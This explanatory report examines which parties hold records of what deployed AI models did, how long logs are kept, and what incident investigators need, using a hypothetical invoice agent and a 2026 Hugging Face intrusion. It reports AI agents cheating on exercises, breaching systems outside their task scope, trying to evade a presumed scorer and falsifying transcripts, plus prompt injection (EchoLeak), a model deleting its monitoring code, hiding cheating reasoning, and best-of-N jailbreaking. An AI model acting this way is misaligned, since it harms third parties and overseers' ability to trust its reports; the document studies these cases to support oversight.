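# Keeping records of AI models after release, when the developer can no longer see the users

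## How models reach users, and what the developer can still see

AI companies release their models through their own apps, through other companies' products, and as files that anyone can download and run. The release method largely determines who holds records of what a model did. Anyone who later investigates why a model caused harm has to work from those records, which become scarcer as the company that trained the model becomes less involved in its use.

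How much the developer can see of a harmful output depends on how the model reached the user. For example, a bookkeeper might ask an AI agent (a model connected to tools, so it can act as well as write) to pay the week's invoices. One of the emails the agent reads contains a hidden instruction, and the agent orders a payment of £9,000 to a stranger's account. The firm loses the money, and the bank has a record of the transfer. If the bookkeeper was using the developer's own app, the developer's servers received the request, the text of the email and the payment order, all under the bookkeeper's account. If the agent was a feature of an accounting program, the program's maker has most of that information, while the developer may have a request from a corporate customer without the bookkeeper's name, or may have nothing. If the model ran on a computer in the office, the only record of what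 the agent did is whatever the software on that computer saved to disk.

### The parties and the terms

The developer is the organisation that trained the model and first released it. A deployer puts the model, or a product built on it, to use, and the end user is the person who uses it. Any company in between, such as a cloud platform, a reseller or an app maker, is an intermediary. One company can have several of these roles. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, give the example of OpenAI, which develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the app. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes longer chains, with several deployers working in sequence or in parallel, and a "recipient", whom the system acts on but who had no part in its development or use. The supplier whose invoice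 went unpaid would be a recipient.

The legal terms match these roles only roughly. Under the EU's AI Act, a "deployer" is whoever uses a system "under its authority". A "provider" develops a system and releases it under its own name or trademark, so an app maker can be the provider of a system that runs on someone else's model. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applies these definitions case by case. It counts a journalist who tests a product already on the market as a deployer. Its coders were instructed to ignore the "developer" and "deployer" fields in public incident databases, which follow other definitions. The same word may therefore refer to different companies in different sources.

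A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones, because most are released without the training data or the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A derivative is a model made by changing another one, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), merging it with a second model or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. The original's licence terms do not reliably carry over to the derivative.

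An activity log records everything that goes into and comes out of a system. For an agent, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes the user's prompt, the developer's or deployer's standing instructions, the web pages and emails the agent read, its reasoning trace (the text it writes while working towards an action), its actions, and the times and identifiers that link these records. It also calls for logs from the scaffolding, the ordinary code around the model that passes messages to tools and back. The retention period is how long anyone keeps the log before deleting it.

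### Six channels

A developer can see the most when people use its model through the developer's own app. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can link requests and follow a piece of work from start to finish. A developer that hosts its model can also act on what it sees. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists setting rate limits, cutting off an account, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model as possible responses.

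The developer's API (application programming interface) lets another company's software send requests to the same servers. Every prompt and output still passes through them, but the developer can no longer follow a task from one request to the next. For the same study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had to analyse each in isolation, because it has no reliable way to join separate requests into one agent's session. It could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and it suspected that many apparent data thefts were tests. In the invoice case, the developer would see the order to pay, and the email if the software had passed it on, but would not know whether any money moved.

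A model on a cloud platform may be run by its developer or by the cloud company, and the model's name is little help in telling which. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Claude in two ways. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the first and processes the prompts, while AWS handles billing and identity; in the second, Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the service and processes the prompts. In Microsoft's Foundry store, the arrangement depends on the developer. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the Claude models there, even those on Azure hardware. Microsoft hosts the OpenAI models on Azure and states that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. A customer who buys both developers' models through Foundry can therefore be visible to Anthropic but not to OpenAI.

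Software with a built-in model comes next, though its place in the order is approximate. The app maker deals with the end user and receives the usage data. The developer sees prompts under the app maker's account if the app maker uses the developer's API, but usually sees nothing if the app maker gets the model through Bedrock.

When a customer runs a licensed copy of a model on its own servers, the developer receives almost no data from it. Poolside, which develops coding models, describes an older arrangement of this general kind, in which its software runs inside the customer's own cloud account, model traffic stays off the public internet, and Poolside does not access the customer's data. Under a licence, the developer still has the customer's name and a record of what it delivered.

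A developer that releases downloadable weights cannot take them back. It also can no longer observe deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse to its source, according to Tse and colleagues. Their framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself and so has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

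A model with open weights may still run on a company's servers, where its use can be recorded. The Chinese lab Moonshot offered hosted access to its Kimi K3 model first and published the weights eleven days later, on July 27, 2026. Its guidance recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run them, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) concludes that for anyone without such equipment, being able to download the model is still far from being able to use it. Most people who want a model of that size will rent it from a company that hosts it, and that company receives the prompts. Some developers also host their own models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how Alibaba with Qwen and IBM with Granite both give away weights and sell access to the same family of models. A single model can therefore be available through several channels on the same day,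 and an investigator has to find out which one a particular request came through.

### Who is in a position to see what

For each channel, these are the parties that could see the five things an investigator would want. A party that could see something did not necessarily keep a record of it.

| Channel | Prompt and output | End user's identity | Tool actions | Exact model version | Harm in the world |
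|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer, end user | Developer (account details) | Developer, for tools that run through the app | Developer | End user, victim |
| Developer's API | Developer, deployer | Deployer; developer knows its own customer | Deployer; developer sees the calls the model requests | Developer | Victim, sometimes deployer |
| Cloud platform | Platform, deployer; developer only if it runs the service or the terms require sharing | Deployer; platform knows its own customer | Deployer; whoever runs the service sees the calls the model requests | Whoever runs the service | Victim, sometimes deployer |
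| Software with the model built in | App maker, and the host behind it | App maker | App maker | Host; app maker if it noted the version | End user, victim, sometimes app maker |
| Licensed copy | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer; developer knows what it delivered | Victim, sometimes customer |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, if they tracked changes | Victim, sometimes whoever runs the copy |

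The developer is missing from the last column in every row. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this an observability gap. The company hosting the model sees the calls and the account behind them but not what the agent then did outside, while the victim sees the damage and cannot tell which company's model was involved, let alone which account. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew that OpenAI's agent was the attacker until the two investigations came together. The evidence was split between the two organisations even though OpenAI was running its own model without an intermediary.

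Chocron and colleagues propose a way to join the two halves of the record, assuming that the host's log gives a session identifier for every call. Anthropic's description of its public API suggests that this assumption is optimistic, at least if a session means everything one agent did on one job. A host can more reliably link a call to a paying account.

Even parties close to the user can have incomplete records of an agent's tool actions. Ezell and colleagues point out that when an agent operates a browser, the log may consist of snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The user may be the only one who knows which permissions the agent had or which software was on the machine. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context that users supply.

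The model version is often hard to record. Many companies host the same open-weight model, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that their versions can differ in compression, safety filters and the length of text they accept. It separates three levels of identity: the family (such as Qwen), the named variant, and the exact set of released weights. Many public catalogues don't clearly distinguish them. Customers can also obscure the version. In Foundry, a customer can give its Claude deployment any name and then uses that name in its requests, so a log that copied only that field might contain "invoice-bot" instead of the model and date an investigator needs.

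### Three ways to lose contact

When a developer cannot say what its model did, one of three things has happened, and each calls for a different repair.

The developer may never have had the data, as with a downloaded model running on private hardware, or with what an API customer's software did after receiving the model's answer. The developer can't be ordered to produce a record it never had, so someone at the point of use has to make the record at the time.

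In other cases, the developer had the data but did not keep it, either because the retention period ran out or because the customer had a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs by default. Keeping data longer would fix this but reduce privacy. A quick request to preserve the data would also work if the complaint arrives early enough.

In the remaining case, another party holds the record and has no duty to hand it over. The obstacle is a contract, which can change quickly. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). For earlier models on Bedrock, that data had stayed with AWS. By November, the requirement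 had ended. AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS keeps the content, does any human review itself and shares nothing with the developer. Google Cloud still tells customers that they must share this data with Anthropic to use Fable 5. Whether Anthropic could look up the bookkeeper's request would therefore depend on which cloud the accounting program's maker used, and when.

### Monitoring and retention

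Much of the data that developers and platforms collect is for live monitoring rather than investigation. Live monitoring checks traffic as it passes, or soon after, to stop harm by blocking an output, slowing an account or alerting a reviewer. Retention keeps the traffic so that someone can explain the harm later. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between ongoing oversight, which checks that a system stays within approved bounds, and retrospective investigation, which has to establish what the system was and what had changed once someone alleges a failure.

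Monitoring and record-keeping can each exist without the other. Microsoft says its automated abuse review of Azure-hosted models stores no prompts or outputs, and that it keeps a sample only where human reviewers may need to look. Google Cloud lets customers save samples of requests and responses to their own database table, which nobody may read until someone complains.

The common compromise is to keep only the traffic that monitoring flagged, which leaves investigators without a record of anything it missed. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains traffic flagged by an automated classifier for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, but retains all traffic for Claude Fable 5. An order to pay an invoice, for example, looks like ordinary business. If the classifier passes one, AWS keeps no copy under the first rule, but keeps a copy for up to 30 days under the second. Some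 records can remain even when the text does not. For Claude on Azure hardware, Anthropic stores safety-classifier scores, identifiers and billing data on its own systems without the prompts. These could show that a request took place and how suspicious it looked, but not its content.

In the middle channels, the deployer's own log is therefore the record most likely to be complete. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that customers keep at least their last 30 days of logs, partly to investigate possible misuse. Customers can ignore this recommendation, and a firm that kept only 30 days of logs would no longer have the relevant ones when it noticed the missing £9,000 at the end of the quarter.

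## What an investigator must establish, and which records answer it

An investigator looking into the bookkeeper's missing £9,000 has to find out what happened, which model and version ordered the payment, who or what prompted it, why the model complied, and whether it would do so again. The bank's record of the transfer helps answer only the first question.

The answers also determine whether the loss counts as misuse, accident or misalignment. In misuse, a person deliberately gets the model to do harm. In an accident, the model makes a mistake while working on its task. A misaligned model competently pursues something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. The payment order looks the same in each case. If the log shows that the bookkeeper typed in the stranger's account number, a dishonest employee misused the agent. If the number came from a hidden instruction in an email, an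 outsider misused it. If there was no such instruction and the agent copied the number from the wrong document, the loss was an accident. But the agent might have noted in its reasoning that the account does not belong to the supplier, and that paying it anyway would clear the task list. That would point to misalignment, and tidying up the supplier records would not stop it.

Real cases often have more than one cause. An agent that follows an instruction hidden in an email is serving an attacker, but it has also failed its user, because a better agent would have ignored the instruction. Investigators still need to know how much each cause contributed, because the remedies differ. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the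 system faster, or meant to escape oversight. If it was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures.

Each question depends on different records:

| Question | Records that answer it | What stays open without them |
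|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Tool calls and their results, with times; the victim's own records | Whether the agent's order went through, and what else it did |
| Which model and version? | Model identifier, date, settings and host | Whether other users face the same fault |
| Who or what prompted it? | Account details, the system prompt, the user's prompt and everything the agent read | Whether the user, an outsider or nobody intended the harm |
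| Why did it act so? | The reasoning trace beside the inputs and actions; records of training and later changes | Whether the cause was a mistake or an unwanted aim |
| Would it do so again? | The same version, its full inputs and permission to run it | Whether a fix works |

### From causes to records

Ezell and colleagues explain why an incident happened by adapting aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the causes of accidents into four levels, from a pilot's error to the practices of the whole organisation. Their version for AI agents has three categories that form a chain. System factors make a failure more likely, contextual factors trigger it, and a cognitive error immediately precedes the harm. An investigator uses the categories to list possible causes, then looks for the record that could confirm or rule out each one.

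System factors come from how a company built the agent. They include the training data, human feedback, learning methods, scaffolding and system prompt (the developer's or deployer's standing instructions). Because these factors stay the same from one use to the next, a single bad factor can cause a whole class of incidents. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed its system prompt. A dated log of changes would be enough to find that cause. A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. Even with all of its own records, OpenAI could only suspect that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the flattery.

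Contextual factors are specific to a particular task, such as an ambiguous instruction, a tool with more permissions than the task needs, or a web page with false or malicious text. Some of them can't be detected from the final answer. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that looks up each customer's order history before giving advice. When the order database receives too many requests, the lookup fails and the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone who read only the conversation would conclude that the model had become careless, but the tool's error log would show that the model never received the data.

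The last category, cognitive errors, covers four functions an agent performs in sequence: observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. The invoice agent could have gone wrong at any of them. It might have overlooked a note that the supplier's bank details had not changed, or mistaken the hidden instruction for one from the bookkeeper. It might have understood that the payment was suspicious but put finishing the job first. Or it might have chosen the right payee but entered the wrong account. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe visible flaws in behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind.

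To test these possible causes, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. Ezell and colleagues set out which of these records help identify system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System prompts, scaffolding logs and change logs help with system factors. User prompts, outside material such as emails, and all information about the tools help with contextual factors. Within the activity log, only the reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and the timestamps and identifiers help with all three. A company that discards the traces to save space therefore loses much of its evidence about cognitive errors. The scheme separates the categories a little too sharply, because it lists emails only as evidence of context, yet an investigator needs both the email and the trace to show that an agent misread the email.

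Tool information is the easiest part to forget, because much of it never passes through the model. Ezell and colleagues want a record of the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it (the contents of a shopping cart, for example), any errors, and how the agent got access. For the invoice agent, that would include the list of approved payees on the morning of the payment. If the stranger was on that list, someone had prepared the fraud in advance.

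They want each incident report to include only the exact model and system version, the tools, and settings that reveal nothing sensitive, with a redacted log if necessary. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and training documentation and give them to investigators on request. They would store full logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation began. They could set a longer period from the start for agents that help with financial decisions or hold account credentials, such as the bookkeeper's agent, which does both.

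### EchoLeak

Without these records, an analysis may get no further than describing what could happen, as the public advisories on EchoLeak do. In this attack, which researchers at Aim Labs discovered in 2025, an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. This type of attack, also used on the bookkeeper's agent, is called prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

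Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to the public information and find a gap in every category. Among the system factors, Copilot's scaffolding evidently failed to catch the malicious input or the outgoing confidential data. Its design is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a filter was missing, broken or too weak. The context was an inbox that an attacker could write to, but little public information exists about which emails would have worked. A customer searching old mail for earlier attempts would therefore not know what to look for.

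The public information also does not show which cognitive error Copilot made. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, in which case marking untrusted text more clearly might solve the problem. But it may also have recognized the commands as malicious and complied anyway, and then clearer marking would achieve little.

Three records could narrow this down: activity logs containing the email, intermediate prompts and outputs; reasoning traces; and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the patch. The documentation matters for more than assigning blame, because without it nobody outside Microsoft can judge whether the patch stops this type of attack or only the examples the researchers sent in.

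### Replay

An investigator can test an explanation by replay, which means running the same model version on the same inputs and settings to see whether the behaviour recurs. The investigator can also change one thing at a time and run the model again. If the invoice agent pays the stranger when the hidden instruction is in the email, but never after it is removed, the instruction was the cause. If the payments continue without it, the investigator needs another explanation.

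Ezell and colleagues say an investigator needs the exact model and system version, the complete inputs, the scaffolding code, the runtime environment, and settings such as the temperature and random seed. A language model usually chooses each next word partly at random. The temperature controls how strongly it favors the most likely words, and the seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. Serious cases may also require access to the model's internal workings, which a developer would normally allow only on its own premises or through a special interface.

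Because of this randomness, one replay without the behaviour proves very little. If the agent pays the stranger in 1 out of every 100 such situations, the chance of seeing no bad payment in n independent replays is 0.99ⁿ, which is still about 37% after 100 replays. The investigator needs about 300 replays to bring it down to 5%. But a single recurrence is enough to establish that the model can behave this way.

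Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because the web pages and accounts they used may have changed or closed, and some actions, such as sending money, should not be repeated. The investigator can feed the agent the tool results from the original log, if the log contains them. That works only until the agent does something it did not do originally, such as opening a different email, because the log has no result for that action. From there on, the investigator has to build a realistic copy of the tools.

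### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is quicker to use than a replay and can reveal things that a list of actions cannot. During one OpenAI evaluation, an agent wrote in its trace that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests on its code (Baker and colleagues, 2025). Ezell and colleagues cite this work as a reason to keep traces.

They also cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) for the main limitation, which is that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. If a trace sets out a harmful plan and the agent then carries it out step by step, an investigator still has strong evidence of what drove the action. A trace with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence, since the real cause may be missing from the text.

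Training can make a model's reasoning traces less reliable. Baker and colleagues found that when developers penalise a model for reasoning about cheating, it can learn to hide the reasoning and still cheat. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer penalised the model for the content of its traces during training. The activity log does not contain this information. It belongs in the system documentation, which only the developer has, so even a deployer with a complete log could not tell how reliable the traces were.

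### The Hugging Face inquiry

The fullest public test of such records is an inquiry into the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, carried it out with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

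The incident arose in internal cybersecurity testing, not customers' use of a released model, so it is close to a best case for record-keeping. OpenAI wrote the prompts, ran the models and owned the machines they ran on. It also had the reasoning traces, and no customer's privacy or contract prevented it from sharing them. Investigators of a released model would usually be worse placed in all these respects.

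#### Matching the two sets of records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on July 16. The company's forensic analysis reconstructed about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The security company Elastic reports that commercial AI models had refused to process the attack material because of their safety filters, so Hugging Face used its own analysis agents. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that by late July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points. Hugging Face could establish what had happened in great detail, but it did not have the prompts or the reasoning.

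OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their evidence of the intrusion. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment when OpenAI found out that it was responsible. Hugging Face then reported that its own evidence included the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

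The match therefore rested on a few stolen credentials, a server name and a shared account, none of which was intended for matching records. A correlation identifier, a code that lets two organisations match their separate records of the same request, would have linked the records directly, but there wasn't one. The companies were also lucky that both were investigating in the same week and that one had just published an account of the incident. The server name was also in Hugging Face's evidence, but OpenAI's report does not say when anyone noticed it. If the agents had belonged to one of a developer's many customers, the server name might have led only to that customer or to a cloud company.

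#### What the clean-up removed

Some evidence disappeared during repairs, though the two reports leave it unclear how much. In May and June, agents misused an internal OpenAI server, leaving messages for one another on it. OpenAI says it took this server offline on July 5 and preserved its storage. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI switched to a fresh server on July 6 and attested that this erased all the messages. These statements can both be true if the messages were erased from the working system but survive in the preserved storage, but neither report confirms this. OpenAI's report quotes one of the May messages, so at least part of the record still exists. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before July 6 and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing.

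The second clean-up began on July 19. OpenAI preserved the files from the outside storage account before removing them, and on July 20 it copied the message board the agents had used during the attack. It also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began to rebuild a database and its storage systems. OpenAI does not say in its report whether it copied these machines and systems first. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, but could not rule it out.

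Neither report suggests that OpenAI deleted anything to hide it. A company under attack has good reason to wipe a compromised machine quickly, but an investigator will want a copy first. OpenAI did copy the files from the outside account first, and those were the files that revealed the connection to Hugging Face.

#### Over a thousand transcripts

Wijk and colleagues made three two-day visits to OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, each containing the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. When the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, they found that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

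For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. Some were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300. The investigators again drew 100 messages at random. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant message-board activity, with the rest missing mainly because some transcripts broke off early or had gaps after a system reset.

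The larger set changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With the larger set, they could reconstruct large joint projects and estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, whereas OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Tamper-evident logs could help to settle that disagreement. An outside investigator who accepts a developer's selection of logs without testing it against an independent record, such as the message board in this case, may miss most of what happened.

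The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing budget. The investigators found points where an agent's transcript showed the time, for instance because it had run a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, the test overrepresents stretches with many known times, and elsewhere a few estimates may be hours out. OpenAI did retrieve exact times for 20 actions as a check, so at least some of the data existed in another system. Storing a timestamp with each action would have taken almost no effort by comparison.

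No team could have read all this in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators relied on AI agents to search them, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

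#### What the records could answer

The records showed clearly that about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The agents' prompts came from more than one source. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity exercises and told them to use one specified method. Once they found the message board, they also received requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. A log of only OpenAI's prompts would have missed these messages.

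The traces were most valuable for explaining why the agents acted as they did. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, and they hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's set-up contained no such check. An investigator with only the list of actions would have had trouble guessing that the agents were trying to evade a check that did not exist. An AI classifier labelled 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time as interested in the scorer, but the investigators did not have time to check its labels closely.

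The traces are also evidence against calling the incident an accident, because agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and nearly all of them carried on. Nobody had asked them to attack it, so this was not misuse in the ordinary sense. That leaves misalignment, although the context contributed heavily. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the board.

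The usual doubts about traces apply here too. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, which makes deliberate concealment in the traces less likely. They also searched for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning and found none. But the text was often clipped and hard to understand, and the researchers marked some of their paraphrases as guesses.

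#### What the investigators could not do

Before the inquiry began, METR had set out what access this kind of investigation needs. The list below follows The Decoder's account of METR's requirements.

| Access that METR asks for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, for analysis; no access to the main model |
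| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | A bit over 90% of the relevant message-board activity, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data with classifiers, to see how often similar behaviour occurred | Outside the agreed scope |
| For deeper work, removing parts of the training data to measure their effect | Outside the agreed scope |

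METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the incident and excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. Wijk and colleagues say they noted every omission important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

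The public therefore has only OpenAI's own account of the causes in training. OpenAI searched the records of past training runs and found that agents had earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. It also found that this behaviour had become more common as training went on. Ezell and colleagues would call this the system factor behind the incident. The outside investigators could not confirm it from transcripts of the incident alone.

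They could not replay the incident either. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that even its own researchers could not access it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company. OpenAI did not delete the model, so a later investigation could in principle still run it under secure conditions. So far, the evidence on whether the behaviour would recur comes from a test OpenAI designed after the incident. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack computer systems during these exercises can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the public product's system prompt and scaffolding. Its report does not say which model it tested.

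## Logs kept by developers that run the model themselves

OpenAI could reconstruct its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion because its staff still had the transcripts. Developers that serve the public delete most customer traffic on a schedule. The time an investigator has before the records are deleted depends on the product, the model, the customer's contract and whether a classifier flagged the conversation at the time.

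### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

The table shows the main retention periods in late 2026. OpenAI's come from its API documentation and, for deleted chats, from the ChatGPT listing in Slack's app directory. Anthropic's come from its documents *How long do you store my data?*, for consumer plans, and *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*, for businesses.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
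|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat that the user has deleted | Normally gone within about 30 days | Gone within 30 days |
| API prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days; a full 30 days for the most capable models |
| Sessions of agents that the developer hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Text flagged as a possible violation | Longer than 30 days where needed to prevent harm | Up to 2 years |
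| Text under zero data retention | None, except images flagged as possible child abuse material | None, unless flagged or required by law |

Consumer chats stay in the user's history until the user deletes them, so they can last for years, but a wrongdoer can also have them erased. If a dishonest bookkeeper arranged the £9,000 payment through a personal Claude account and deleted the chat that afternoon, Anthropic would delete its copy within 30 days unless a classifier had flagged the chat. Anthropic keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

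If a user consents to training, Anthropic may keep their chats for longer, up to five years, but in a de-identified form inside its training pipelines. Researchers could perhaps use this data to see how often a behaviour occurs, but it would be poorly suited to finding one person's conversation.

For API customers, how long records are kept can depend more on the product they choose than on the headline retention period. OpenAI separates abuse-monitoring logs, which it keeps to enforce its rules, from application state, which it stores so that a feature works. A request to its main text endpoint leaves both for about 30 days by default. A session on its hosted agent service also leaves a 30-day abuse log, but the application state stays until the customer deletes it. Two invoice agents that do the same job on the same model can therefore leave very different records because their engineers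 chose different products for convenience.

Anthropic promises on its privacy page to delete API prompts and outputs within 30 days, but it states in its developer documentation that it does not retain them by default, except for its most capable models. These statements are hard to reconcile unless 30 days is a maximum. An investigator who looks for the text of a request to one of the other models ten days after it was sent could not count on finding it.

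The exception covers Anthropic's Covered Models, which so far are the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards. The 30-day rule for Fable 5 on Bedrock applies to all of them, on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. By default, no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled route, for instance after a flag. A log they cannot alter records each access.

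Business customers can sometimes get much older records from their own administrative tools. An organisation can use Anthropic's Compliance API to retrieve transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions that ran on employees' machines. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years by default. OpenAI's equivalent platform for enterprise logs keeps data for 30 days, so customers who want it for longer must download it regularly. An investigator should ask the customer's administrator about these tools before concluding that no records remain.

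Other companies have chosen different periods. According to its 2025 documentation, Google kept Gemini API data for 55 days to monitor for abuse. Its consumer app deleted activity after 18 months by default, but Google could keep chats chosen for human review for up to three years. The Chinese developer DeepSeek set no fixed number of days in its privacy policy that year, and how long it kept data depended partly on how long the user had an account. Both companies may have changed these terms since.

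A legal demand can override a developer's schedule for deleting logs. In 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

### Zero data retention

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier store their clients' information, so they ask for zero data retention (ZDR). ZDR is available only to business customers that the developer approves, and OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules.

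Even under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its policies. If a classifier caught the hidden instruction in the invoice email, Anthropic may therefore still have the text. Otherwise, it would have at most a score indicating that nothing looked wrong.

OpenAI's standard ZDR terms have a narrower exception, for images that may show child sexual abuse. However, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice. It may then store flagged content and have people read it under an arrangement called Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks. Under another arrangement, it stores content in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

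Customers with ZDR can also use features that ZDR doesn't cover without noticing. Anthropic's API keeps data from batch jobs for 29 days, data from code-execution containers for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or someone deletes them. The documentation warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features. A company may therefore tell an investigator in good faith that it has ZDR while a copy of the invoice file is still on Anthropic's servers.

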